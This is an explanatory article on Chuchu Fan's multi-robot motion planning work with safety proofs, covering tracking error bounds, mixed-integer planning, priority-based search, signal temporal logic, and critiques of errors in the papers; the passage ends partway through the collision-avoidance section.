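# Chuchu Fan's work on multi-robot motion planning with safety proofs and signal temporal logic

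## Before 2021: planning for robots that cannot follow a path exactly

Chuchu Fan is an associate professor in MIT's aerospace department (AeroAstro), where she leads the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM). The lab uses formal methods to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended, where engineers would otherwise rely on field tests and simulations. According to MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), the lab's applications include drones, satellites, self-driving cars and medical devices.

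Motion planning means computing how a robot should get from one place to another without hitting anything. Fan co-wrote two planners that do this for several robots at once and provide a proof, before any robot moves, that the robots will not collide. *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Nonlinear Dynamics and Bounded Disturbances* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, deals with robots that only have to reach their goals. *Multi-agent Motion Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) deals with tasks that have deadlines and ordering rules. Both planners build on a method for a single vehicle from *Fast and Guaranteed Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Vehicle Models* (Fan, Miller and Mitra, 2020).

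### Why dynamics make planning hard

Real vehicles cannot follow every line on a map exactly, so planning their motion takes more than geometry. As Moldagalieva, Okumura and colleagues point out in *db-LaCAM* (2025), a car cannot rotate in place and has to roll while steering to change its heading. A plan that ignores this may contain moves that no car can make.

The two-wheeled vehicle that Chen and colleagues used as an example shows why a robot may be unable to follow a planned path exactly. Its state consists of a position (x, y), a heading θ, a speed v and a turning rate ω. The position x changes at the rate v cos θ + d₁, y at the rate v sin θ + d₂, and the heading at the rate ω + d₃. The motors act only on the speed and the turning rate, through a force and a torque. The sine and cosine make the dynamics nonlinear. The same force moves the vehicle differently depending on its heading,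 so a planner cannot simply add up the effects of separate inputs. The force and torque are limited, so the vehicle needs time to reach a new speed or finish a turn. The terms d₁, d₂ and d₃ are disturbances, such as wind or wheel slip. The planner is given only their maximum size, and a guarantee has to hold for every sequence of disturbances within that limit.

A planner could search directly for the inputs, but it would have to search over continuous functions of time, subject to nonlinear differential equations. Another approach divides the state space into small cells and plans over the cells. With 50 cells per variable, a vehicle with three state variables needs 125,000 cells, and one with six needs more than 15 billion. Sampling-based planners avoid this growth by trying random points. A well-known example, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), grows branches from the start until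 one reaches the goal. But these planners commonly consider only the geometry of the vehicle and the free space, so they don't guarantee that the vehicle will keep to the path when it moves.

These problems get worse with more robots. Ten vehicles with five state variables each have a joint state of 50 variables, and any of 45 pairs could collide. Moldagalieva and colleagues note that single-robot planners applied to the joint state do not scale beyond a few robots. Researchers have made much more progress on a simplified problem, multi-agent path finding, in which robots are points that move between the nodes of a graph in synchronized steps. Finding the best solution even to that problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Methods that produce suboptimal solutions can handle thousands of robots, but they leave out the robots' dynamics, so real robots may be unable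 to execute the resulting plans.

### A planner, a controller and a bound between them

Fan and colleagues separated the problem of driving a vehicle to a given waypoint from the problem of choosing the waypoints. Control engineers have good methods for the first problem. They design a tracking controller, a feedback rule that compares the vehicle's current state with the point where it should be and computes the steering and speed from the difference. For the second problem, an algorithm chooses waypoints and joins them with straight segments to form the reference path.

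A car cannot follow such a path exactly, because the path's direction changes instantly at each corner and no finite steering input can change the car's heading instantly. The reference path therefore serves as the centre line of a tube that the vehicle is guaranteed to stay inside. The tube's radius is the tracking error bound ε, the greatest distance the vehicle can stray from the point where it should be. Given ε, the planner can keep the whole tube clear of obstacles without considering the dynamics.

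The catch is that the tracking error of a nonlinear vehicle generally depends on the path. The planner would need the error to choose the path, and the path to compute the error. Fan and colleagues got around this with a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of the error that never grows while the controller is at work. For a car it is

V = ½(eₓ² + e_y²) + (1 − cos e_θ)/k₂,

where eₓ and e_y are the position errors, e_θ is the heading error and k₂ is a setting of the controller. Along a straight segment V cannot increase. At a corner the position error does not jump, since neither the car nor its reference point does. The heading error does jump, but the heading term always lies between 0 and 2/k₂, so a corner can add at most 2/k₂ to V. It follows that a car which starts within a distance ℓ of the path is, during segment i, never farther from its reference point than

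√(ℓ² + 4i/k₂).

The formula does not depend on the waypoints' positions, so an engineer can compute the bound before choosing a path. The tube widens with each segment. With ℓ = 0.2 and k₂ = 100, its radius is 0.28 on the first segment and 0.53 on the sixth. The two later planners use a single ε for the whole path. Chen and colleagues compute it in advance from the vehicle's dynamics, while Sun and colleagues assume it comes with the controller.

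The 2020 algorithm starts with one segment and adds more until a solver finds waypoints that keep the tube clear of obstacles and end it inside the goal. If it reaches the maximum number of segments without success, it divides the set of possible starting states into smaller pieces and plans for each piece separately. Smaller pieces give a smaller ℓ and a narrower tube.

Fan and colleagues proved that this algorithm is sound, which means that every plan it returns meets the reach-and-avoid specification. From every starting state that the plan covers, the vehicle reaches the goal region without touching an obstacle. The algorithm is not complete, so it may not find a plan even when one exists. For some starting states, it can stop and report that it has found nothing.

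The proof also requires an engineer to supply the tracking controller and a suitable Lyapunov function, and the authors say designing such controllers is far from automatic. The reference point moves at constant speed, and the model has no disturbance term. The authors left limits on the vehicle's inputs to future work. The 2020 paper therefore covers nonlinear dynamics but not limited acceleration or disturbances, which the 2021 planner addressed.

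The authors tested their tool, FACTEST, on a car, a mobile robot, a hovercraft and an underwater vehicle, in scenarios with up to 22 obstacles. Of the 16 runs, 14 took less than a second. The other two, both in a scenario with 19 obstacles, took 1.54 and 1.62 seconds, so the abstract's "sub-second" slightly overstates the speed (the FACTEST web page lists about 0.65 seconds for the same two cases). Planning took longer when the start was less certain. In a zigzag corridor, the car needed one plan and 0.04 seconds when the starting set had a radius of 0.2, but 16 plans and 0.92 seconds when the radius was 0.8.

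On the 19-obstacle scenario, Fan and colleagues also compared FACTEST with two tools that divide the state space into cells. SCOTS needed 513 seconds and Pessoa 14,044. I would not treat these times as a direct comparison of the algorithms, because they come from an earlier paper on SCOTS and because FACTEST starts with a tracking controller and a Lyapunov function, which take much of the work to produce. RRT did not find a path in that scenario within 5,000 iterations, though Fan and colleagues warn that their RRT code may not have been optimised.

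### Turning obstacles into linear constraints

All three papers use nearly the same construction to have a solver keep a tube clear of an obstacle. The construction needs obstacles with flat faces and no dents, such as boxes, so a more complicated shape has to be split into several of these.

The planner moves every face of the obstacle outwards by the tracking error bound plus the robot's radius. (The 2020 paper treats the vehicle as a point, so it needs only the error bound.) If the reference path stays outside the enlarged obstacle, the robot's body stays outside the real one. For example, with a robot of radius 0.3 and an error bound of 0.2, each face moves out by 0.5. A square obstacle with x from 4 to 6 and y from −1 to 1 then grows to cover x from 3.5 to 6.5 and y from −1.5 to 1.5.

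The planners accept a segment only if both its ends lie beyond the same face of this square. The region beyond a face is a half-plane, and a straight segment with both ends in a half-plane stays inside it, so the segment cannot enter the square. Checking only the waypoints would not be enough, because a segment can cut across a corner of the square while both its ends lie outside.

The test rejects the segment from (3, 1) to (4.5, 4), even though the segment passes outside the enlarged square's top left corner. When it reaches the height of the top face, y = 1.5, it is at x = 3.25, still to the left of the square.

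| Face | Beyond it if | (3, 1) | (3.4, 1.8) | (4.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | x < 3.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Right | x > 6.5 | no | no | no |
| Top | y > 1.5 | no | yes | yes |
| Bottom | y < −1.5 | no | no | no |

The start is beyond only the left face, and the end is beyond only the top face. An extra waypoint at (3.4, 1.8) is beyond both, so the test accepts the segment from the start to the waypoint (left face) and the segment from the waypoint to the end (top face). This waypoint lies on the original segment, so the planner has split the robot's route in two without changing it.

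The test is thus sufficient for safety but not necessary. If a segment misses a single obstacle but fails the test, cutting it once always produces two pieces that pass. This is because a half-plane that contains any part of a segment contains at least one of its ends, so the half-plane outside one face must contain the segment from its start to some point, and the half-plane outside another must contain the rest. Several obstacles may need several cuts. Fan and colleagues wrote that their solver finds a path with k segments around the enlarged obstacles if one exists, but the example shows that this claim is slightly too strong. If the goal is a small region around (4.5, 4), a path with one segment exists, but the solver finds nothing until it is allowed two. The second segment then has a wider tube under the 2020 bound. In the 2021 planner the tube does not widen, but each segment has a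 minimum duration, so an extra waypoint can make the path take longer.

A solver must also handle "or", because the condition is that both ends are beyond the left face, or both beyond the right, and so on. The 2020 paper passes the formula to Yices, a solver that accepts "and" and "or" directly and returns any waypoints that satisfy it. The later planners look for a route that is fast as well as safe, using a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, such as the arrival time, in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

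The translation is called the big-M method. Each face gets a 0/1 variable z and each constraint gets some slack, using a constant M larger than any distance on the map, say 100. For the left face, both ends of the segment must satisfy

x ≤ 3.5 + 100(1 − z_left).

When z_left is 1, this is the original condition, and when z_left is 0, it becomes x ≤ 103.5, which has no effect because every point on the map satisfies it. The other three faces work the same way, and a final constraint, z_left + z_right + z_top + z_bottom ≥ 1, requires at least one of the variables to be 1. For the segment from (3, 1) to (4.5, 4), setting any of the four variables to 1 violates a constraint at one end or the other, so all four would have to be 0, which the final constraint forbids.

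The later planners include time in the same program. Each waypoint pairs a position with the time when the robot should be there, and the solver chooses both. The speed limit becomes a constraint that the distance between two waypoints may not exceed the top speed multiplied by the time between them. Replacing the circle of allowed velocities with a polygon makes this constraint linear too.

Most of the computation comes from the 0/1 variables. Each segment needs one for every face of every obstacle, so a path of six segments among ten four-sided obstacles needs 240. The main benefit of separating the controller from the planner is that this number does not grow with the complexity of the vehicle, because the dynamics enter the problem only through a few constants such as ε.

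Other groups also use the same-face test. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira (2025), in *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning*, call it the general state-of-the-art solution to corner cutting, but criticise it because, as seen above, the vehicle needs an extra time step at each corner. Their alternative lets the solver look for a point on the segment that lies beyond both faces, as (3.4, 1.8) does, without making it a waypoint. In their simulations, this gave more efficient routes but modestly increased solving time. Their constraints stay linear because the vehicle's heading must come from a fixed list, a restriction the waypoint planners do not require.

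Enlarging the obstacles also rules out some safe routes, and extra waypoints cannot recover them. The enlarged square keeps its sharp corners, so the planner rules out the point (3.6, 1.4), which is 0.57 from the real obstacle, although the robot needs only 0.5 of clearance. The problem is more serious in narrow gaps. In the example, any gap narrower than 1.0 between two obstacles disappears from the planner's map, although the robot is only 0.6 wide and its real error in the gap might be close to zero. Moldagalieva and colleagues raise this objection to the 2021 planner, arguing that the safe regions around its paths can be overly conservative and that it can then miss a solution that exists.

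## 2021: safe paths for dozens of robots

Chen and colleagues called their planner S2M2, for "Scalable and Safe Multi-agent Motion". It computes a tracking error bound for each kind of robot, then finds the fastest path for each robot separately. If two paths collide, it chooses which robot has to plan around the other.

### One error bound for every path

The 2020 bound grew with every segment, because each corner could add to the error. S2M2 keeps the bound constant by giving the robot enough time on each segment to recover from the last corner.

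The calculation uses reachability envelopes. An envelope contains every state that a robot with its tracking controller could be in at each moment, for a given set of starting states and all allowed disturbances. A vehicle on flat ground behaves the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so the envelope around one straight segment can be shifted and rotated to fit any other segment of the same length and duration. S2M2 therefore avoids the impossible task of computing an envelope for every path and considers only segments that start at the origin and run along the x-axis. For a fixed duration T, these segments differ only in length, which lies between v_min T and v_max T. S2M2 computes envelopes for a series of lengths in this range, measures how far each envelope extends from the moving reference point, and takes the largest distance as ε.

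An envelope is valid only if the robot begins the segment in one of the states that the calculation assumed. This set has to be wide, since a robot that has just reached a corner may be facing the wrong way and moving at the wrong speed. The controller reduces the error as the robot follows the segment. S2M2 looks for a minimum segment duration, T_min, long enough for all the robot's possible states to fit back into the assumed set when the next segment begins. Every segment then starts in the assumed set, so the same ε holds for all of them, wherever the waypoints are. The last segment has its own minimum duration, which gives the robot time to settle inside the goal region.

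In the paper's example, where T_min is 3 seconds, two disc-shaped vehicles make U-turns through a corridor and slow down there to use the full 3 seconds. A vehicle with strong motors for its speed has a smaller ε and a shorter T_min, so it can pass closer to obstacles and turn more often. Engineers can also reduce both values by restricting the vehicle's range of speeds, but trips may then take longer.

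### The fastest path for one robot

Once ε and T_min are known, S2M2 finds each robot's path by solving a mixed-integer linear program. The path is a series of waypoints with positions p₀ to p_K and times t₀ to t_K, and the program minimises the arrival time t_K.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Start | p₀ is the centre of the starting region and t₀ = 0 |
| Speed | the distance from p_{k−1} to p_k, divided by t_k − t_{k−1}, lies between v_min and v_max |
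| Duration | t_k − t_{k−1} is either 0 or at least T_min |
| Obstacles | both ends of each segment lie beyond the same face of every enlarged obstacle |
| Goal | p_K is the centre of the goal region, and the last segment meets its own minimum duration |

The solver can drop an unneeded segment by setting its duration to 0. The method replaces the top-speed circle with a polygon inside it and the minimum-speed circle with a polygon around it. This keeps the robot within its speed limits but rules out some speeds that those limits allow. With an octagon, for instance, the robot's top speed is up to 8% lower in some directions.

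The preprint has a sign error in its big-M formula, which uses a 0/1 variable α to switch constraints on and off. It gives Hx + M(1 − α) ≤ b, but the correct form is Hx ≤ b + M(1 − α). With the wrong sign, setting α to 0 makes the constraint impossible to satisfy instead of switching it off. Each segment would then have to lie beyond every face of an obstacle at once, which no segment can do. The planner did find paths around obstacles, so the error must be in the text and not in the code.

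### Deciding which robot yields

Paths planned for each robot alone will often collide. S2M2 resolves these collisions with priority-based search, which Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) developed for robots on a graph in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*.

Older prioritised planners rank the robots in advance, and each robot plans around those ranked above it. With a bad ranking, the planner can fail on an easy problem. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, robot 1 has to drive along a corridor. Robot 2 starts in the middle, next to a recess, and its goal is one cell closer to robot 1. The planner succeeds if robot 1 ranks higher, because robot 2 then waits in the recess until robot 1 has passed. If robot 2 ranks higher, it drives straight to its goal and stays there, blocking robot 1. Trying every ranking is rarely practical, since ten robots can be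 ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

Priority-based search sets a priority only when two robots' paths collide. S2M2 starts with every robot's fastest path and no priorities. It finds the earliest collision, say between robots A and B, and creates two branches, one in which A yields and one in which B yields. In each branch, the robot that yields gets a new fastest path that avoids all the robots ranked above it. The search continues from the branch with the lower flowtime, which is the sum of all the robots' finishing times, and returns to the other branch only if the first one fails. It stops when no paths collide.

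Chen and colleagues preferred this to conflict-based search, a well-known method that forbids a robot from being in a certain place at a certain time. Such rules suit a grid with time steps but are hard to write efficiently when space and time are continuous.

They also changed the search to postpone some replanning. In the original version, when a robot gets a new path, the lower-ranked robots that now collide with it replan immediately. S2M2 replans only the robot that yields in the current collision and leaves any others for later, which scaled better in their tests. But two robots may collide again after the search has set their priority. The original version prevents this, and the limit on its search depth depends on that guarantee.

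Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and colleagues (2019) had already combined error bounds with priorities. They precomputed a tracking error margin for each robot and coordinated the robots with a sequential priority ordering. Their system also predicted how people would move. S2M2 differs by searching for the priorities.

### How much space and time one segment blocks

A lower-priority robot must treat each segment of a higher-priority robot's path as a temporary obstacle. On flat ground, the obstacle is a rectangle containing every place the other robot could be during the segment. If l is the error bound plus the robot's radius, the rectangle is 2l wide and 2l longer than the segment. For drones, the obstacle is a tube, which the planner encloses in a flat-sided shape. The whole obstacle stays blocked for the segment's full duration, although the other robot occupies only part of it at any moment.

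Chen and colleagues do not report the value of ε in their experiments, so this example uses the earlier robot, with a radius of 0.3 and an error bound of 0.2, which makes l 0.5. The robot drives from (0, 0) to (6, 0) at a speed of 1, from t = 10 to t = 16. The planner blocks a rectangle 7 long and 1 wide for all 6 seconds. At any moment the robot is somewhere inside a circle of radius 0.5, so the planner blocks about nine times the area the robot could be in.

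Suppose a second robot of the same kind is to cross this path at x = 0. The crossing is safe from t = 11, because the first robot's reference point is then 1.0 past it, which leaves room for both robots and both errors. The planner keeps the crossing closed until t = 16. Splitting the first robot's segment at (3, 0) would reopen it at t = 13, but with a T_min of 3 seconds the planner could not split the segment any further. The planner's objective also does not favour splitting, because the first robot's program minimises only that robot's arrival time.

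The second robot's segment, from t_{k−1} to t_k, is acceptable if both its ends lie beyond the same face of the rectangle (enlarged by another 0.5 for the second robot). Otherwise it has to finish before the blocked period or start after it:

t_k < 10 or t_{k−1} > 16.

The preprint swaps the two indices and gives t_{k−1} < 10 or t_k > 16. That condition would accept a segment running through the rectangle from t = 9 to t = 12, when the first robot may be in the way. The sentence before the formula describes the rule correctly, so this is probably also a slip in the text.

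Blocked regions also make the program larger. A robot can avoid each one in six ways, by staying outside one of its four faces or by passing before or after the time it is blocked. If each way has its own 0/1 variable, a path of six segments needs 36 variables per region. A robot that yields to ten others, each with a six-segment path, has 60 regions to avoid and needs 2,160 variables, compared with 240 for the ten fixed obstacles in the earlier example.

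### Plans that the search cannot find

*An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) points out that a priority lasts for the robots' entire journey. A robot that yields to another at one crossing has to yield to it at every other crossing too. Ma and colleagues proved that some solvable problems have no solution under any fixed set of priorities. Some other problems can be solved with fixed priorities, but the plans take longer. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the best plan takes 7 steps, with robot 1 going first at one crossing and robot 2 at another, but any plan with fixed priorities takes at least 8.

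S2M2 is therefore neither complete nor optimal, as Chen and colleagues say. When Ma and colleagues tested planning with priorities on 20 × 20 grids, the flowtime was never more than 4% above the optimum. Their method also planned for 600 robots on a large game map in 35 seconds, though in that test robots disappeared on reaching their goals and so could not block others. I don't expect S2M2 to do as well on either measure, because each of its robots blocks a whole segment until it reaches the segment's end, while a robot on a grid blocks one cell for one time step.

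### Whether the plans are "provably" safe

Chen and colleagues describe the plans as provably safe. This is true if ε is correct, because the constraints then keep the robots far enough from obstacles and each other. But the way they computed ε doesn't fully guarantee that it is correct.

They calculated the error only for sampled segment lengths, so the error could be slightly larger at a length between two samples. They could have covered this by adding a margin for how much the error can change between samples, but they don't mention one in the paper.

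A more important gap comes from DryVR, the tool they used to compute the envelopes. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, designed it for systems that engineers can simulate but cannot easily describe with equations. DryVR runs simulations from random starting states and estimates how quickly two nearby trajectories can move apart. It looks for constants C and γ such that

distance at time t ≤ distance at the start × C e^(γt).

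Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a straight line, so the task is to find a line above all the simulated points. DryVR then widens the simulated trajectories by this bound to get an envelope.

A line above all the simulated points may still be below some points that the simulations missed, so the guarantee is statistical. According to the 2017 paper, (1/η) ln(1/δ) random samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the line fails on less than a fraction η of the points. By this formula, 461 samples give 99% confidence that the line fails on less than 1% of the points. The number needed may be somewhat higher, because the proof treats the line as fixed before sampling, but the algorithm chooses it afterwards.

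Fan, Qi and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 new simulations for each type of motion. Bounds learned from more than 10 simulations held at 96% of points, and those learned from more than 20 held at over 99.9%. This is good evidence that DryVR works, but a proof of safety must cover every point, and their soundness theorem applies only if the learned bounds are correct.

Chen and colleagues also do not explain how the disturbances enter the calculation. The 2017 method assumes that the starting state determines the whole trajectory. Two vehicles that start in exactly the same state but meet different winds will move apart, yet the formula above puts the distance between them at zero.

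The planner does not depend on DryVR. Chen and colleagues write that any tool for computing nonlinear envelopes would do, and cite Flow* and CORA, which work from a vehicle's equations. If such a tool supplied rigorous envelopes and a margin were added for the sampled lengths, "provably" would be a fair description of ε. The plans in the experiments are more accurately described as safe if the estimated bound is correct.

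The paper also does not say how a robot is treated after it reaches its goal, and a better ε would not fix this. The task forbids collisions at all times, so a parked robot must remain an obstacle to the others, but the paper describes blocked regions only for segments, which have an end time.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested S2M2 on three maps, with 25 random sets of starts and goals for each number of robots and a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They evaluated the planner and its plans, and reported no trials with real robots.

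Up to 60 ground vehicles with a radius of 0.5 drove on two benchmark maps from a path-planning competition, Arena (49 × 49) and Den502d (251 × 211). The baseline on these maps was ECBS-CT, a planner from *Optimal and Bounded-Suboptimal Multi-Agent Motion Planning* by Cohen, Uras and colleagues. On the third map, Wall (13 × 13 × 5), up to 25 small quadrotors had to fly through three windows in a wall. The baseline there was MAPF/C+POST, a 2018 planner by Hönig and colleagues that first plans on a network of sampled points and then smooths the result into flyable trajectories.

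S2M2 needed far less preparation time. For the ground vehicles, it computed the error bound and minimum duration in 0.33 seconds. ECBS-CT took 0.27 seconds per robot on the Arena map and 18.18 seconds per robot on Den502d, which is about 1,100 seconds for 60 robots. For the quadrotors, S2M2 took 0.83 seconds and MAPF/C+POST took 1,571 seconds. S2M2's preparation depends only on the vehicle, so it does not have to be repeated for a new map. The runtimes below exclude preparation.

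On Arena, S2M2 took about half as long as ECBS-CT for most instances when ECBS-CT could return plans within a factor of 1.5 of its optimum, and about a third as long when the limit was 1.2. On Den502d, S2M2 was about ten times faster with fewer than 40 robots and took about half the time in most instances. It also failed less often, and still solved more than 90% of the instances when ECBS-CT failed on half. On Wall, S2M2 took less than a second for 10 quadrotors. It was faster than MAPF/C+POST on most instances only when there were fewer than 20 quadrotors.

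The table shows the average flowtime, with the average per robot in brackets. The ECBS-CT figures are for the 1.2 limit, except for 40 robots on Arena, where only the 1.5 limit has a result.

| Map | Robots | S2M2 | Other planner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 10 | 382 (38.2) | 868 (86.8) | 56% |
| Arena | 40 | 1,366 (34.2) | 4,555 (113.9) | 70% |
| Den502d | 10 | 1,292 (129.2) | 1,567 (156.7) | 18% |
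| Den502d | 30 | 3,963 (132.1) | 4,621 (154.0) | 14% |
| Den502d | 50 | 7,289 (145.8) | 7,799 (156.0) | 7% |
| Den502d | 60 | 8,682 (144.7) | 9,452 (157.5) | 8% |
| Wall | 5 | 48 (9.6) | 80 (16.1) | 40% |
| Wall | 10 | 103 (10.3) | 142 (14.2) | 28% |
| Wall | 15 | 162 (10.8) | 200 (13.4) | 19% |
| Wall | 20 | 231 (11.5) | 230 (11.5) | 0% |
| Wall | 25 | 299 (12.0) | 315 (12.6) | 5% |

The large gains on Arena are weak evidence of how well S2M2 coordinates robots. ECBS-CT builds its paths from five basic motions and sixteen headings, while S2M2 can choose any direction. With only 10 robots on the map, collisions are unlikely to explain why ECBS-CT's robots took more than twice as long, so much of the difference probably comes from the restricted motions. But S2M2 also had a harder task, because it allowed for disturbances and a more realistic vehicle.

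The averages may also cover different instances for the two planners, since the paper does not say how failures were counted. S2M2's average time per robot on Arena fell from 38.2 to 34.2 as the number of robots rose from 10 to 40. Adding robots should not make the others faster, so the average may leave out hard instances that S2M2 failed to solve.

On Den502d, the gain shrank because S2M2's robots took longer. Their average time rose by 12% as the number of robots grew from 10 to 60, while ECBS-CT's hardly changed. Blocked segments may delay robots more as the map fills up, but Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation. On Wall, S2M2's average rose by 25% as the number of quadrotors grew from 5 to 25, but that accounts for less than half of the lost advantage. The rest came from a drop in MAPF/C+POST's average from 16.1 to 12.6.

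## 2022: tasks written in signal temporal logic

S2M2 takes each robot to a single goal, and someone has to decide beforehand which robot goes where. Many jobs are more complicated, such as a rover that must take readings before transmitting them, or a delivery with a deadline. Sun and colleagues kept the timed waypoints and the tracking error bound, but let the user describe the task in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about continuous motion over time. Instead of planning one robot at a time, they used a single mixed-integer linear program to choose the waypoints of all the robots together, so no robot has priority over another.

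### What the operators mean

An STL formula is true or false at a given time t. The simplest formulas are true when the robot is inside a region, and operators combine these into longer formulas.

| Operator | Symbol | True at time t if |
|---|---|---|
| Not | ¬A | the robot is outside region A at time t |
| And | φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| Or | φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at t |
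| Eventually | ◇[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b |
| Always | □[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time between t + a and t + b |
| Until | φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ is true from t to t′ |

A robot meets its specification if the whole formula is true at time 0. "Visit A within 10 seconds and avoid B for a minute" becomes ◇[0,10] A ∧ □[0,60] ¬B. Operators can also be nested, so ◇[0,60] □[0,5] A means that at some point in the first minute the robot starts a stay of at least five seconds in A. The "until" operator, U, expresses ordering. For example, ¬Door U[0,60] Key requires the robot to stay away from a door until it has visited the key's location.

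The preprint defines "always" with "there exists" instead of "for all". That would make "always" mean the same as "eventually", and a robot could satisfy "always avoid B" by being outside B for a single moment. The paper's proof uses "for all", so the mistake is confined to the definition. The wrong symbol has carried over into *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Le, Noorani and colleagues, 2024), which builds on the 2022 method.

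### Formulas for several robots

Multi-agent STL (MA-STL) starts with ordinary STL formulas, each about one robot, and joins them with "and" and "or". This is enough to leave the assignment of tasks to the solver. Suppose two robots have to visit goals A and B within 60 seconds, and it does not matter which robot visits which goal. With a subscript for the robot, the formula is

(◇[0,60] A₁ ∨ ◇[0,60] A₂) ∧ (◇[0,60] B₁ ∨ ◇[0,60] B₂).

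Each "or" becomes a choice between 0/1 variables, like the choice of a face when a robot passes an obstacle. The solver assigns goals and plans routes in the same calculation, so it can give a goal to a robot farther away if the nearest one has the slowest route. With three robots and four goals, there are already 81 ways to assign each goal to one robot, and the user does not have to list them.

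MA-STL can join formulas about different robots with "and" and "or", but only outside the temporal operators, so each temporal operator applies to a single robot. "Robots 1 and 2 meet in A" would be ◇[0,60] (A₁ ∧ A₂), which MA-STL does not allow. The nearest permitted formula, ◇[0,60] A₁ ∧ ◇[0,60] A₂, is also true if robot 1 leaves A long before robot 2 arrives. MA-STL also cannot express "robot 2 stays out until robot 1 has opened the door", or "some robot is always watching the entrance" if the solver is to choose when the robots take turns.

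A user can get around this by fixing the time. The formula □[30,35] A₁ ∧ □[30,35] A₂ makes the robots meet, since both have to be in A from t = 30 to t = 35. But the user has to choose the meeting time, or list several possible times joined by "or", and choosing times well is much of what a planner is for. Collision avoidance is also a condition on two robots at the same moment, so MA-STL cannot express it either, and the planner needs a separate rule for it.

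### From a formula to constraints on segments

A formula refers to infinitely many moments, but the program has only a few waypoints. Sun and colleagues therefore give each segment a condition for each part of the formula. If the condition for a part φ is true on a segment, φ is true from every moment of that segment.

A segment counts as outside a region if it passes the earlier planners' same-face test, and as inside if both its ends are in the region shrunk by the safety margin. "And" and "or" carry over directly. The temporal operators are harder because their time windows shift with the time at which the formula is evaluated.

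For example, the task might be "eventually in [5, 10], be in the goal", with waypoint times 0, 4, 9 and 12. The first segment lasts from 0 to 4. The window runs from 5 to 10 when measured from t = 0, and from 9 to 14 when measured from t = 4. A visit to the goal counts for every moment of the first segment only if it falls in the window for each moment, and these windows share only the times from 9 to 10. The program then looks for a segment that includes some time in this shorter window and lies entirely in the goal.

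| Segment | Time | Meets [9, 10]? | Can satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 4 | no | no |
| Second | 4 to 9 | only at t = 9 | yes, if all of it is in the goal |
| Third | 9 to 12 | yes | yes, if all of it is in the goal |

In general, for a segment from time s to time e, the condition for ◇[a,b] φ is that some segment satisfying φ overlaps the window [e + a, s + b]. The segment from s to e can last at most b − a, because otherwise the windows for its first and last moments would not overlap. In the example, this limits the first segment to 5 seconds.

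This is stricter than the original formula. A robot that drives through the goal between t = 6 and t = 7 does what the user asked, because the formula only has to be true at time 0. The program rejects the path with these waypoints because the visit falls outside [9, 10] and because the second segment is only partly in the goal. Extra waypoints solve both problems. If the first segment ends at t = 1, the window grows to [6, 10], and waypoints at the goal's edges make the visit a segment of its own. Le and colleagues describe the conditions as stricter than necessary. Their version for delays is sound but not complete, partly because it keeps the same-face test.

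### The proof, and paths that end too early

The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. It begins with the regions and shows for each operator that if the conditions are correct for the smaller formulas, they are correct for the larger one.

For "always", the condition on a segment from s to e is that φ's condition is true on every segment that meets [s + a, e + b]. If t is any moment in the segment and t′ is any moment between t + a and t + b, then t′ lies between s + a and e + b, because t lies between s and e. The segment that contains t′ therefore meets [s + a, e + b], so φ's condition is true on it, and φ is true at t′ by the induction hypothesis. This holds for every such t′, so □[a,b] φ is true at t.

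The argument assumes that some segment contains t′. Sun and colleagues require only that the last waypoint time t_K is no later than a limit T, so a path may end sooner. Suppose the task is □[20,30] C, "be in the charging area from t = 20 to t = 30", and the solver considers a path that ends somewhere else at t = 12. No segment overlaps the window, so the condition counts as true and the program would accept the path. But a robot that stopped at the end of the path would not be in the charging area during the window. An objective that rewards early arrival would favour such a path.

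"Eventually" does not have this problem, because it requires an actual segment in the window. "Always avoid B" does not have it either if the robot parks at the end of its path, since that point is already outside B. The problem matters when "always" requires the robot to be in a certain place later.

A common STL convention would close the gap. *BluSTL* (Donzé and Raman, 2015), a MATLAB toolbox that generates controllers from STL formulas, uses trajectories long enough to decide whether the formula holds. For □[0,10] ◇[1,6] φ, that means a length of 16, the sum of the two upper limits. The 2022 constraints do not impose such a minimum. Le and colleagues set the last waypoint time equal to T, which is sufficient provided that T is at least as long as the formula needs. The induction holds with this extra constraint, so the flaw is easy to repair, but the assumption needs to be stated in the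 theorem.

### Keeping the robots apart

S2M2 plans a robot's path around paths that are already fixed, so the faces of every blocked rectangle are known. In the 2022 method, the solver computes all the paths at once, so the direction of a rectangle's faces would depend on unknown waypoints. Testing another unknown waypoint against those faces would multiply one unknown by another, which a linear program does not allow. Sun and colleagues therefore use a cruder test based on the triangle inequality.

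Take one segment from each robot's path, with lengths L₁ and L₂ and midpoints m₁ and m₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be any points on the two segments. Going from m₁ to m₂ by way of q₁ and q₂ cannot be shorter than going directly, so

|m₁ − m₂| ≤ |m₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₂| + |q₂ − m₂|.

No point on a segment is farther from the midpoint than half the segment's length. The first and last terms on the right are therefore at most L₁/2 and L₂/2, which gives

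|q₁ − q₂| ≥ |m₁ − m₂| − (L₁ + L₂)/2.

Each robot can stray from its reference point by ε, and its body extends a further r. Two robots of the same kind cannot touch if

|m₁ − m₂| ≥ (L₁ + L₂)/2 + 2(ε + r).

Every pair of segments from different robots must either satisfy this condition or not overlap in time. Geometrically, each segment is the diameter of a circle, and the enlarged circles must stay apart. A circle fits a long, thin segment poorly.

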